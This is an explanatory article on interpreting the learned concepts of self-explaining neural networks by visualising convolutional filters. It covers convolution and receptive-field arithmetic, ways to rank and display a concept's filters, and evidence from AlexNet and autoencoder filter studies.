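# Visualising the filters of convolutional encoders to explain learned concepts, and why it can show no clear pattern

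## What does it mean to explain a learned concept by its filters?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to classify images. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and outputs a score for each possible label, such as each of the ten digits. The layers compute these scores using thousands or millions of other numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. Because nobody chose the weights individually, a person cannot simply look up why the network labelled a picture "7".

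A network can be designed so that its last step is easy to follow. Its first part, the concept encoder, reduces the image to a few values, called concepts, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those values. A person can inspect a sum with five terms, but it explains something only if they know what each concept stands for, and learned concepts have no names.

One way to name a learned concept is to look at the network's weights. Convolutional layers keep their weights in small arrays called filters, which can be displayed as tiny pictures. Someone who looks at the filters feeding a concept might recognise the stroke, edge or texture that the concept measures. How likely this is depends on what a filter does.

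### One filter on a small grid

A filter, or kernel, is often three weights high and three wide. The layer lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter one step along and does the same again. Here is a 5×5 image in which 1 is bright and 0 is dark, with a filter and the result:

```
image           filter          feature map
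1 1 1 0 0       1  0 -1         0 3 3
1 1 1 0 0       1  0 -1         0 3 3
1 1 1 0 0       1  0 -1         0 3 3
1 1 1 0 0
1 1 1 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers only bright pixels, so its column of −1s cancels its column of 1s and the sum is 0. One step to the right, the 1s still lie on bright pixels but the −1s lie on dark ones, so the sum is 3. The grid of sums is the feature map. It is smaller than the image because the filter fits at only three positions in each direction. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) show in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that an input of width *i* and a filter of width *k* produce an output of width (*i* − *k*) + 1 if the filter moves one step at a time and the image has no added border of zeros.

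Turning the image on its side, so that the bright part lies above the dark part, makes every sum 0. Swapping bright and dark in the original image turns the 3s into −3s. The filter measures only a drop in brightness from left to right, as one could guess from its weights, which are positive on the left and negative on the right. More generally, the course notes *Convolutional Networks* state that a large response indicates that the patch strongly matches a spatial pattern to which the filter responds. The intuition behind reading filters is that if a large response means a match, the filter should be a picture of what it matches.

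The filter above is hand-made, and the intuition is useful only if learned filters are equally easy to read. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows a simple case where they are. It uses a white image that contains a black band, and a hand-made filter with the two weights 1 and −1 marks both edges of the band. A new filter then starts at random values and is adjusted over ten rounds to reproduce the same output. Its weights end at about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the original. This case is easy because there is only one layer and one filter, and the target output came from a filter of exactly this shape. A classifier is trained only to fit the labels, and its output depends on many filters together.

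Strictly speaking, the operation above is cross-correlation. True convolution first flips the filter left to right and top to bottom. Dive into Deep Learning explains that the choice doesn't affect a trained layer's output, because training with true convolution finds the flipped weights. A picture of those weights would therefore be upside down and mirrored.

### Channels, ReLU, pooling and the receptive field

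A real layer has many filters, and each produces a feature map that forms one output channel. Inputs also have channels, such as the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. A filter therefore needs a separate slice of weights for each input channel. The layer applies each slice to its own channel, adds the results, and passes only the sum to the next layer. In a two-channel example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, the slices yield 19 and 37, so the output is 56.

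A layer with 16 input channels and 32 output channels has 512 slices, and each output channel depends on 16 of them at once. Dive into Deep Learning also warns against assuming that each channel detects one thing. Training makes the channels useful jointly, so a particular mixture of channels, or "some direction in channel space", may detect edges rather than any single channel.

After the sums, the layer usually adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear step. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone. In the example above, the −3s from the swapped image become 0, so the channel now responds to edges that go from bright to dark and outputs 0 for edges that go the other way. Without a nonlinear step between them, two convolutions in a row are equivalent to a single larger convolution, so one could display the pair as one larger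 filter. With ReLU in between, a single filter no longer represents the pair exactly.

Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small window of values with one number, either the largest (max pooling) or the average. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* shows that max pooling with a 2×2 window still detects a pattern that has moved by one element. Classifiers often need this tolerance to small shifts, though it loses the pattern's exact position. Pooling has no weights to display, but it changes the input to all later filters.

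The receptive field of a unit (a single channel or neuron that someone studies on its own) is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a 3×3 filter in the first layer, that is simply a patch of 3×3 pixels. Further in, it grows. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) contains a formula for the width of the region in a network of *L* layers without branches:

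$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer *l*, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer *i*, the number of positions its window moves at each step. For a 3×3 convolution, followed by 2×2 pooling with stride 2 and another 3×3 convolution, the width is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels. This means 8×8 = 64 pixels can affect each output of the second filter, although each slice of that filter has only nine weights.

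Those 64 pixels do not have equal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence follows a bell curve across the region, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has real influence.

Only the first layer's weights correspond to pixels, so a person can compare a first-layer filter directly with a patch of the image. The weights of a second-layer filter correspond to positions in feature maps, so they can't be compared with an image patch in the same way.

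### The self-explaining neural network

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes reading concepts from filters as one option within a larger design, the self-explaining neural network (SENN). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start with linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and sums the results to make a prediction. They consider this interpretable because the inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the direction and strength of its input's effect, and the effects add up.

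Then they loosen it in two ways. Concepts take the place of raw inputs, since single pixels mean little to people, and the coefficients may change from image to image. The result is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where *x* is the image, $h_i(x)$ is the value of concept *i*, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance score of that concept for this image. The concept encoder *h* computes the concepts, and a second network computes the relevance scores. With several classes, each concept has one relevance score per class.

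Suppose two concepts have the values 0.9 and 0.2, and their relevance scores for the label "7" are 2 and −1. The first contributes 1.8 and the second −0.2, so the score for "7" is 1.6. The explanation of the prediction is the list of concepts and their relevance scores, which have to be read together. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post by graduate students who re-implemented the model and found its explanations hard to interpret, points out that a negative concept value with a positive relevance score counts against the label.

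So far nothing stops the model from cheating. The relevance network can be as large as its designers like. Imagine that every concept were stuck at the value 1 for all images. The relevance scores could then do all the classifying by themselves, and the "concepts" would be decoration. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say as much in general terms: without constraints, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Their remedy lies in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

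$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{stability}} + \xi\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the prediction differs from the true label *y*. The numbers λ and ξ weight the other two terms.

The second is the stability term, which the poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola labels "robustness loss". It pushes the relevance scores to act like the coefficients of a linear model in the neighbourhood of each image:

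$$L_{\text{stability}} = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x) \rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how the prediction changes when each pixel changes slightly, and the Jacobian $J_x^h(x)$ measures how each concept changes. If the relevance scores were constant near *x*, the chain rule would make the gradient equal to the Jacobian weighted by those scores. The penalty measures the difference between the two. It also discourages the model from fixing every concept at 1. Such concepts do not change with the pixels, so the Jacobian is zero and the penalty is the whole gradient of the prediction. The model could then avoid the penalty only by giving every image the same score.

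On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the term lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% with λ = 0 to 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting.

The third term compares the image with a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which a decoder network produces from the concept values alone. This term is large when the concept values retain too little information about the image.

Later work has kept SENN's general form more than its stability term. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, call SENN a pioneering study and note that later work in its framework departed from the gradient constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still describes concept learning without concept labels as using an encoder, a relevance network and a weighted sum.

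### Three aims for concepts, and three ways to say what they mean

None of these terms makes a concept meaningful to a person. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set out three aims for concepts, and the loss addresses at most two of them.

Fidelity means that the concepts should preserve the relevant information in the image, and the reconstruction term enforces it. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough for any one image. Sparsity encourages this by pushing the model to have only a few concepts active at a time, but it does not guarantee that those concepts do not overlap. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a re-implementation, observes that one concept for digits could still mix thickness with roundness.

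The remaining aim, grounding, is that people should be able to understand a concept immediately. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formal definition of a self-explaining model requires each $h_i(x)$ to be an interpretable representation of the image, but no term in the loss brings this about. Other formal definitions are even more permissive. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines a concept as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, which includes average brightness and functions that nobody could put into words. Grounding therefore has to happen after training, when a person looks at something and decides what the concept is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this part "more subjective" and suggest three things to look at.

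- **Exemplars:** the few real images in a dataset for which the concept has its highest values. The 2018 paper calls these "prototypes", a word that most authors keep for learned reference cases with which a model compares its input.
- **Generated inputs:** synthetic images that an optimisation procedure builds to make one concept high and the others low. In symbols, the procedure searches for the *x* that maximises $h_i(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x)$.
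- **Filters:** the learned weights themselves, which one would inspect "by looking at the filters associated with each concept" in a convolutional encoder.

They used exemplars in their experiments and left the other two for future work. The idea of explaining a concept by its filters first appeared in this literature in a single sentence, without being tested.

Exemplars and generated inputs show what goes into the encoder when a concept's value is high, but the viewer has to guess what those inputs have in common. From one set of exemplars, mostly 7s, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that the concept "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes". That may be right, but the exemplars would look much the same if the concept measured the horizontal bar or the angle where the two lines meet. Filters seem to offer a way to avoid this guessing, because they are the numbers the encoder computes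 with. Displaying them therefore starts with an advantage in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. But a person may still be unable to see from those numbers what they do to an image.

It is also unclear which filters are "associated with each concept". In the MNIST model, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, which links every value it receives to every output. Each concept therefore has its own weight for every position in every final feature map. This means every filter contributes to every concept, some strongly and some hardly at all. Picking out a concept's filters requires a rule, and the paper doesn't give one.

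Later work on concepts learned without labels has mostly explained them by means other than filters. For example, *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such networks had explained their concepts, through dataset images and through optimised images, and adds a method based on a pretrained image generator.

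### Four kinds of picture

The method causes confusion partly because "visualising a filter" can refer to different kinds of pictures. The lecture slides in *DL Basic Concepts* (Heneka, 2022) list filters, activations, activation maximisation (which produces generated images) and saliency as separate things to examine, which is a useful distinction.

Weights are the numbers inside a filter, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every image. Filter visualisation, in the strict sense, displays these weights. Activations are the values a filter produces on one particular image, such as the 0s and 3s in the feature map above, and they change with each image. A generated image is an input that an optimisation procedure constructs to activate a chosen unit or concept strongly, so it depends on the procedure as well as the network. A saliency map is a heat map over one input image that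 scores how much each region mattered to an output. Parekh and colleagues note that it shows more readily where a model focuses than which features it uses there.

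## How are the filters that feed a concept found and displayed?

Every filter in a SENN's encoder contributes something to every concept, so to explain a concept by its filters, one first measures those contributions. The encoder's last layer makes this fairly easy because it only multiplies and adds. One can start at the concept, find the channels that change it most, display the filters that produce those channels, and repeat the search one layer earlier.

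### From a concept back to its channels

Let $a_k[u,v]$ be the value in the last feature map of channel *k* at row *u* and column *v*, after ReLU and pooling. The value of concept *i* is then

$$h_i = b_i + \sum_{k}\sum_{u,v} R_i[k,u,v]\,a_k[u,v]$$

The numbers $R_i[k,u,v]$ are the concept's readout weights, and $b_i$ is its bias. If an encoder applies another nonlinear step to this sum, the formula gives the value before that step.

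The readout weights for any one channel form a grid the same size as its feature map, so they can also be displayed as an image. This readout map shows where in the image the channel's pattern raises the concept's score and where it lowers it. If the map is positive along the top and negative along the bottom, the pattern raises the score when it appears high in the image and lowers it when it appears low down. Some networks average each feature map before the last layer, so all positions share one weight and the map is a single number.

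A figure titled *Opening the black box* shows how a filter and a readout map work together in a very small network that sorts images of genetic data into "neutral" and "sweep", a sweep being the trace of natural selection. The network's filter, two weights high and one wide, detects differences between consecutive rows. The figure shows it next to the map of weights that the network applies to the filter's output. A black band at the top of this map means that variation among the top rows makes the prediction "neutral" more likely. The filter alone doesn't show which rows matter, because it slides over all of them in the same way, and the map alone doesn't show that the network is responding to variation between rows.

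That network has only one filter, but most encoders have many channels, which have to be ranked. The simplest score for a channel is the overall size of its readout map, for example the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Squaring keeps positive and negative weights from cancelling. But a large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies hardly varies. Suppose that, at one position, channel 4 has a readout weight of 2 and activations between 0 and 0.1, while channel 9 has a readout weight of 0.5 and activations between 0 and 3. A ranking by weights puts channel 4 first, even though it can change the concept by at most 0.2 and channel 9 can change it by up to 1.5.

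Raw weights are also partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply every weight in channel 4's filter, along with its bias, by 20. ReLU and pooling pass the factor on unchanged, so the activations now run from 0 to 2. If we then divide the channel's readout weight by 20, making it 0.1, the concept has the same value for every possible image, but the channel drops far down the ranking.

A better score uses the channel's actual contribution to the concept for an image *x*:

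$$c_{i,k}(x) = \sum_{u,v} R_i[k,u,v]\,a_k[u,v](x)$$

One computes each channel's contribution for a few thousand images and ranks the channels by how much it varies, for instance by its standard deviation. The average would be a worse choice, because a contribution that is the same for all images only acts as part of the bias. The choice of filters therefore depends on the set of images, although the filter pictures still show only weights.

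Even this ranking can mislead when two channels have similar feature maps and readout weights of opposite sign, because both score high although their contributions largely cancel. A simple check is to keep the few highest-ranked channels, hold all the others at their average contribution, and recompute the concept on a set of images. If the new values closely track the original ones, the kept channels account for the concept on those images. If a close match requires most of the channels, any small selection of filters will leave out much of what determines the concept.

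### Putting the weights on screen

Each channel on the short list has a filter with one slice for every channel in the previous layer. These slices also need ranking, and by the same reasoning, the size of each slice should be multiplied by the typical activation of its input channel. The highest-ranked slices lead to channels in the previous layer, and the process repeats back to the filters that are applied directly to pixels.

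Image software often scales each slice separately, so that its lowest weight is black and its highest is white. A slice with weights between −0.01 and 0.01 then looks as strong as one with weights between −1 and 1. Zero also has no fixed shade, so a viewer can't tell which weights add to the sum and which subtract from it. Using one colour scale with the same limits for all slices of a filter solves both problems, if zero is white, positive weights are red and negative weights are blue. On this scale, the earlier hand-made edge filter, with columns of 1, 0 and −1, has a red column, a white one and a blue one.

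For colour images, the three slices of a first-layer filter can be combined into a single red, green and blue picture. Mid-grey must then represent zero, because colour can no longer show a weight's sign. The best-known example, given in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022), is the set of 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, a classifier of natural photographs. These filters are 11×11 weights, which is large enough for a pattern to be visible. AlexNet's designers displayed only the first layer because the nonlinear steps between layers can make pictures of later weights misleading. The channels of later layers also no longer represent colours.

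### A worked example: SENN's digit encoder

In their appendix, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola specify 10 and 20 channels for the two convolutional layers of their MNIST encoder, and one output per concept for its fully connected layer. They do not give the filter or pooling window sizes, but they describe the model without the stability term as "slightly modified from LeNet", an early network for reading digits. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks (LeNet)* builds that network with 5×5 filters and 2×2 pooling, so the example here assumes the same sizes. It also assumes no border of zeros around the image, although LeNet has one in its first layer.

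An MNIST image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Under these assumptions, the encoder has the following parts:

| Part | Size of each feature map | What there is to display |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 10 channels | 24×24 | 10 filters of 5×5 |
| Pooling | 12×12 | nothing |
| Second convolution, 20 channels | 8×8 | 200 slices of 5×5 |
| Pooling | 4×4 | nothing |
| Fully connected layer | one value per concept | 20 readout maps of 4×4 per concept |

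One concept therefore comes with 230 small pictures, which contain 5,570 weights (250 + 5,000 + 320). If the first layer had LeNet's border, the readout maps would be 5×5 and the other pictures would stay the same.

Choosing the three highest-ranked channels cuts this to 43 pictures (3 readout maps, 30 slices and the 10 first-layer filters). All the first-layer filters stay because each second-layer channel takes input from every one of them. Keeping only the strongest few slices per channel would reduce the number of pictures further.

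The readout maps show position less precisely than they appear to. By the receptive-field formula, a unit in the second convolution covers 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 = 14 pixels in each direction, and pooling it with neighbouring units widens this to 16. Each of the sixteen cells in a readout map therefore corresponds to a window covering about a third of the image, and neighbouring windows start four pixels apart. A red cell in the top left corner means that the channel's pattern raises the concept when it occurs somewhere in that cell's window.

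All concepts share the same filters. With five concepts, the 210 pictures from the two convolutional layers are identical for each one, and only the readout maps differ. Two concepts may have the same filters at the top of their lists, and a reader could then tell them apart only by their readout maps.

The relevance scores come from a separate network with its own filters. For MNIST, this network has the same two-layer convolutional design as the concept encoder, but its last layer has one output for each pair of concept and digit. With five concepts and ten digits, that makes 50 outputs, each with 20 readout maps. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the concept encoder is again small, with 10 and 20 channels, but the relevance network has five convolutional layers with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, or 434,368 slices in total. Displaying the encoder's filters might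 explain what a concept measures, but it would not explain why the model gave that concept a high relevance score for a particular image.

### Making the second layer readable

The 200 slices are the hard part of the display to interpret. A red square in one of them means "more of this input channel, at this position", which is informative only if one knows what the channel responds to. Inputs other than pixels can also have known meanings. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) describes a network that scores how proteins and small molecules fit together, using 35 input channels, one for each type of atom. Each first-layer filter has 35 slices of 3×3×3 weights, and each slice corresponds to a named atom type. Here too, only the first layer's weights can be interpreted this way, because later layers take in channels that have no names.

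Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) noticed that researchers often show first-layer weights but rarely look at those of other layers. In *Visualizing Weights*, they collect several methods for visualising hidden-layer weights, which they developed on InceptionV1, a photograph classifier with far more channels than SENN's encoder.

**Labelling the channels.** Their main remedy is to put two pictures next to each slice, one showing what its input channel responds to and one for the output channel. They usually generate these pictures by optimisation, which is called feature visualisation. They compare labelling the channels to reverse engineering a computer program, where one has to name the values in the registers before the instructions make sense.

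For example, a second-layer channel might have two strong slices. One takes input from a first-layer channel that responds to horizontal strokes, and its weights are red along the top row. The other takes input from a channel that responds to diagonal strokes, and its weights are red from the top right corner to the bottom left. Each slice alone is a line of red squares, but the labels make it clear that the second-layer channel responds to a horizontal stroke above a diagonal one, roughly the shape of a 7.

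Labelling adds an interpretation of the channels without changing the weights. That interpretation may be wrong or unclear, which is why Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that the technique only moves the problem "from weights to features". The objection is weaker for an encoder with two convolutional layers. The inputs to its second layer are the first-layer channels, whose 5×5 filters can serve as labels without any generated images, though these labels leave out the effects of the bias, ReLU and pooling. In a deeper network, only the second layer can be labelled this way.

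**Small multiples.** A channel has many inputs, so Voss and colleagues arrange the slices in a grid of small pictures, which graphic designers call small multiples. When two families of related channels interact, such as detectors for curves at different angles, the grid can have one family along the rows and the other along the columns. A viewer can then see how the weights change from one angle to the next, which is hard to spot in a single slice.

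The grid preserves the value and position of each weight it displays but omits the weights that were not selected. Voss and colleagues generally show the largest weights, and they note that there tends to be a long tail of small ones. They do not know how much of a channel's behaviour depends on that tail. In SENN's encoder, one could avoid selecting by displaying all ten slices of a filter, but some selection is unavoidable when a filter has hundreds.

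The techniques so far split a filter by input channel, but it can also be split by position. Each of the 25 positions in a 5×5 filter has one weight per input channel, and feature visualisation can generate an image for that weighted mixture of channels. For a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, the resulting grid of images shows windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. The grid makes a whole filter readable at a glance, but it merges all the inputs at a position into one image, so it fails when a position responds to several very different things.

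**Three colours instead of many slices.** The quickest remedy compresses the input channels into three groups and shows them as red, green and blue. Take a filter with 5×5 positions and 64 input channels. Its 1,600 weights form a table with 25 rows and 64 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table by multiplying two smaller ones:

$$W_{25\times 64} \approx S_{25\times 3}\,F_{3\times 64}$$

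The table *S* holds the amount of each group at each position, and *F* holds the share of each input channel in each group. Colouring the 25 positions by *S* combines 64 slices into one picture. Ordinary NMF allows no negative entries in either table, so the groups cannot cancel each other. Weights can be negative, and the one-sided version that Voss and colleagues recommend restricts only one table.

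In SENN's encoder, this would replace the 200 slices with 20 coloured pictures. They would keep the spatial layout of each filter but not show which input channels a colour represents, and would omit anything that does not fit into three groups. Voss and colleagues say that such a picture reveals little about what the weights do in the larger model. They recommend it as a quick check that a network is learning spatial structure. It also reveals oddities such as weight banding, where the last layers' weights form horizontal stripes.

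The groups are more informative if one looks at the channels in each. For example, six InceptionV1 channels respond to places where fine texture meets coarse texture, and two groups of inputs account for much of their weights. One group consists of channels for fine texture and the other of channels for coarse texture, and the six differ mainly in how they arrange the two. But a group can also mix unrelated inputs. ReLU acts on single channels, so one cannot follow a group through it as one can follow a channel. And if each filter has its own three groups, red in one picture is unrelated to red in the next.

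*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) proposes a different factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD). The method unfolds a layer's four-dimensional array of weights into a matrix, which the SVD splits into patterns ordered by strength. A pattern can contain negative entries, so it can include both inputs that raise a channel and inputs that lower it. Keeping all the patterns reproduces the weights exactly, but showing only the strongest again loses the information in the rest.

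The last remedy, **expanded weights**, removes the unnamed channels by multiplying the weights of neighbouring layers together. Suppose a first filter computes the difference between two adjacent pixels, with weights 1 and −1, and a second filter adds two adjacent results, with weights 1 and 1. For pixels *p*, *q* and *r*, the result is (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *r*) = *p* − *r*. The expanded weights are therefore 1, 0 and −1, and they apply directly to the pixels.

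Expanded weights are exact only if there is no nonlinear step between the filters. For the pixels 0, 1, 0, the two differences are −1 and 1, and the expanded weights correctly give their sum, 0. With ReLU after the first filter, the −1 becomes 0 and the true output is 1, not 0. In practice, Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights as gradients through the network, after removing each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one.

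In the digit encoder, replacing max pooling with averaging and leaving out ReLU would turn each second-layer channel into a single 14×14 picture of pixel weights. Applying the readout weights as well would give one 28×28 picture for the entire concept, instead of 230, and a viewer could lay it directly over a digit. But the picture would describe a linear function of the pixels, and the encoder is not linear. If ReLU and max pooling strongly affect the concept's values, the picture may look clear even though the linear function predicts those values badly. Comparing the function's output with the concept's actual values on a set of images would measure the error.

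Expanding across one layer is a milder approximation, and it can show a combined effect that the individual slices obscure. One InceptionV1 channel gets its strongest weights from five channels that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that the channel responds when the centre of its region has no colour. Voss and colleagues also use expanded weights to skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few to save computation. The channels in these layers often respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them would not help much. Expansion can also hide a real influence, because positive and negative paths between two channels can cancel.

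### Has anyone displayed the filters behind SENN's concepts?

In a review of SENN, the research group CREATIS-MYRIAD accepts that the final prediction is easier to explain than in an ordinary network, but objects that the concept encoder and the relevance network are "still complete black-boxes". Displaying the filters might fill this gap, and it is the only suggestion in the original paper that would show what happens inside the encoder.

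Even so, no published work appears to have displayed the filters behind a SENN's concepts, so the proposal seems untested in that model. People who re-implemented or extended SENN looked at other things. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* describes a version that students wrote from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to have a major bug. It first shows exemplars. It then replaces the encoder with one that makes it possible to change a single concept value and decode the result into an image, and shows rows of digits that gradually become wider or more slanted.

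*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* also changes the encoder. It plots the concept values of 4,000 test images as points on a plane and decodes images after adding random noise to their concept values. *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–25 course paper by Gandini and Genoni at the University of Trento, again uses exemplars. Their SENN classified 98.9% of MNIST test digits correctly, but they concluded it failed to provide meaningful explanations.

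Such disappointing results may mean that exemplars are a poor way to explain good concepts, or that the concepts themselves make little sense to people. They are not direct evidence against using filters, because nobody in these projects reported looking at them. Displaying the filters could help to distinguish the two explanations, and the MNIST encoder's size is unlikely to prevent this, since it has 5,570 weights for a concept.

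## When do filters show patterns that people recognise?

Nobody has reported displaying a SENN's filters, so the evidence on whether people can interpret them comes from other networks. In several of these, people can recognise edges, strokes or curves in the weights. In each case, this depended on specific properties of the network or its training, only some of which SENN's digit encoder shares.

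### First layers trained on photographs

The standard example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012 on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of its 96 first-layer filters show stripes at a particular angle, and others show blobs of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, a hand-designed kind that engineers had long used to find edges and textures. A simple Gabor filter for vertical stripes has the weights

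$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi x/\lambda)$$

where *x* and *y* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the filter's centre. The cosine produces stripes λ pixels apart, and the bell curve in front of it makes them fade towards the border. A viewer can tell from the picture which lines and edges the channel responds to.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call it widely accepted that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters when trained on natural images. This tendency is strong but has exceptions. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a network built entirely from convolutions in which the usual Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer, not the first. So a first-layer filter is easy to display because it connects directly to the pixels, but it may not show a familiar pattern.

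When people can recognise patterns in first-layer filters, they can also spot faults in that layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked at the first-layer filters of their AlexNet-like model during training and saw that a few dominated, so they capped the size of each filter's weights. In AlexNet itself, they saw filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between.

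Zeiler and Fergus also found false patterns in their pictures of the second layer, which they made by tracing strong activations back to the pixels that caused them, not by drawing the weights. They blamed the first layer's stride of 4. A filter that moves four pixels at a time can miss or misrepresent fine detail. If an image has stripes five pixels apart, for example, the filter lands on a slightly different part of the stripe pattern at each step, and its output repeats only every twenty pixels. Later layers then receive a coarse pattern that is not in the image.

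Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters in their copy of AlexNet from 11×11 to 7×7 weights and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinct from one another, and fewer were "dead", meaning they had learned almost nothing. The correct label was missing from the model's top five predictions for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1%, and its top prediction was wrong for 38.4%, down from 40.5%.

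In this rare case, looking at filters led to a measurable improvement, though the experiment can't show which change was responsible, because the new model also had a different stride in the second layer and denser connections in three later ones. The result does show that pictures of filters can help an engineer diagnose a network. Diagnosis is easier than explaining a concept, which requires knowing what the network builds from its filters. An engineer can see that a layer lacks filters for medium-sized patterns just by recognising the kinds of filter it has.

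### Autoencoders: noise, sparsity and pooling

AlexNet learned its filters by fitting labels. A SENN's reconstruction term makes its encoder partly an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Researchers were displaying autoencoder filters well before SENN, and small changes in training greatly changed how the filters looked.

The clearest comparison is by Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*. Their autoencoders had one layer of hidden units between input and output. Each unit had a weight for every pixel of the input, so they could display its weights as an image of the same size. (Vincent and colleagues call these images filters too, although they do not slide.) A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted version of an image and has to produce the clean one. The first experiments used patches of 12×12 pixels from photographs of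 natural scenes:

| Hidden units | Training | What the filters looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no noise | small local blobs |
| 200 | no noise | no recognisable structure |
| 200 | no noise, penalty on large weights | some small local blobs |
| 200 | random variation added to every pixel | edges at particular angles |
| 100 | 10% of pixels turned black or white | edges at particular angles |
| 100 | 55% of pixels set to zero | edges and striped gratings |

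A patch has 144 pixels, so a network with 200 hidden units can pass the whole image through. Countless sets of weights would retain all the information, and hardly any of them form a recognisable pattern. A network with 50 units has to compress the patch, but its filters showed only blobs. Vincent and colleagues also tried ten strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the filters were no better. Edges appeared only when enough noise was added. At low noise levels, the filters looked the same as with none.

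They then trained on MNIST digits, setting a share of the pixels to zero. With no corruption, most filters looked like random grey patches and a few like blobs of ink. With 25% and 50% corruption, many more had a clear structure, such as strokes at particular angles or parts of digits such as loops. Intuitively, this is because the network has to fill in a missing pixel using others that tend to be bright or dark along with it, and in handwriting these lie along the same stroke. When more pixels are missing, it has to use pixels further away. Vincent and colleagues started several autoencoders from identical random weights, which also let them compare the same unit at different noise levels. The unit often seemed to "grow" from a random patch into a blob and then into a stroke at about the same place.

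Sparsity, a limit on how many units can be active at once, has a similar effect. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST. For each image, the network kept only the *k* largest activations and set the others to zero. With *k* = 100, the filters showed very small features. With *k* = 40, they showed longer strokes, and with *k* = 10, the patterns were so large that they no longer divided a digit into parts. This would be expected if the network assembles each digit from the patterns of its active units, because each pattern has to cover more of the digit when fewer units are active.

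Makhzani and Frey also tested how useful the features were by training a simple classifier on them. It got 1.54% of test digits wrong with *k* = 40, 1.35% with *k* = 25 and 2.10% with *k* = 10. They considered the tiny features from *k* = 100 too primitive for a simple classifier, though possibly useful as the first stage of a deeper network. The best setting for classification, *k* = 25, produced fairly long strokes, which are also what a person would most like to see in an explanation. This is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, and nobody asked people to interpret the filters.

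The filters also depend on the kind of image. On 8×8 patches of the CIFAR10 photographs, the same method with *k* = 50 produced Gabor filters instead of pen strokes. When the limit was too strict, the same few units were selected repeatedly early in training and the rest never learned. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting at *k* = 100 and lowering it gradually. Without such a schedule, some filters might look like noise only because they were never trained.

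All these filters are as large as the input, so a whole stroke fits into one picture. The filters in a convolutional encoder are much smaller, and an autoencoder with small filters has an easy way to cheat. Consider this filter:

```
0 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 0
```

A filter that copies each pixel to the same place in the feature map is often called a delta filter. This copying is all that a reconstruction requires. The filter is easy to understand, but it provides no information about the images.

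In *Stacked Convolutional Auto-Encoders for Hierarchical Feature Extraction*, Masci, Meier and colleagues (2011) ran into such trivial solutions and got well-shaped filters only after adding max pooling. A plausible explanation is that copying is no longer enough with pooling. If a 2×2 window passes on only its largest value, the decoder doesn't receive the other three, so the channels need to carry information about the surrounding pattern.

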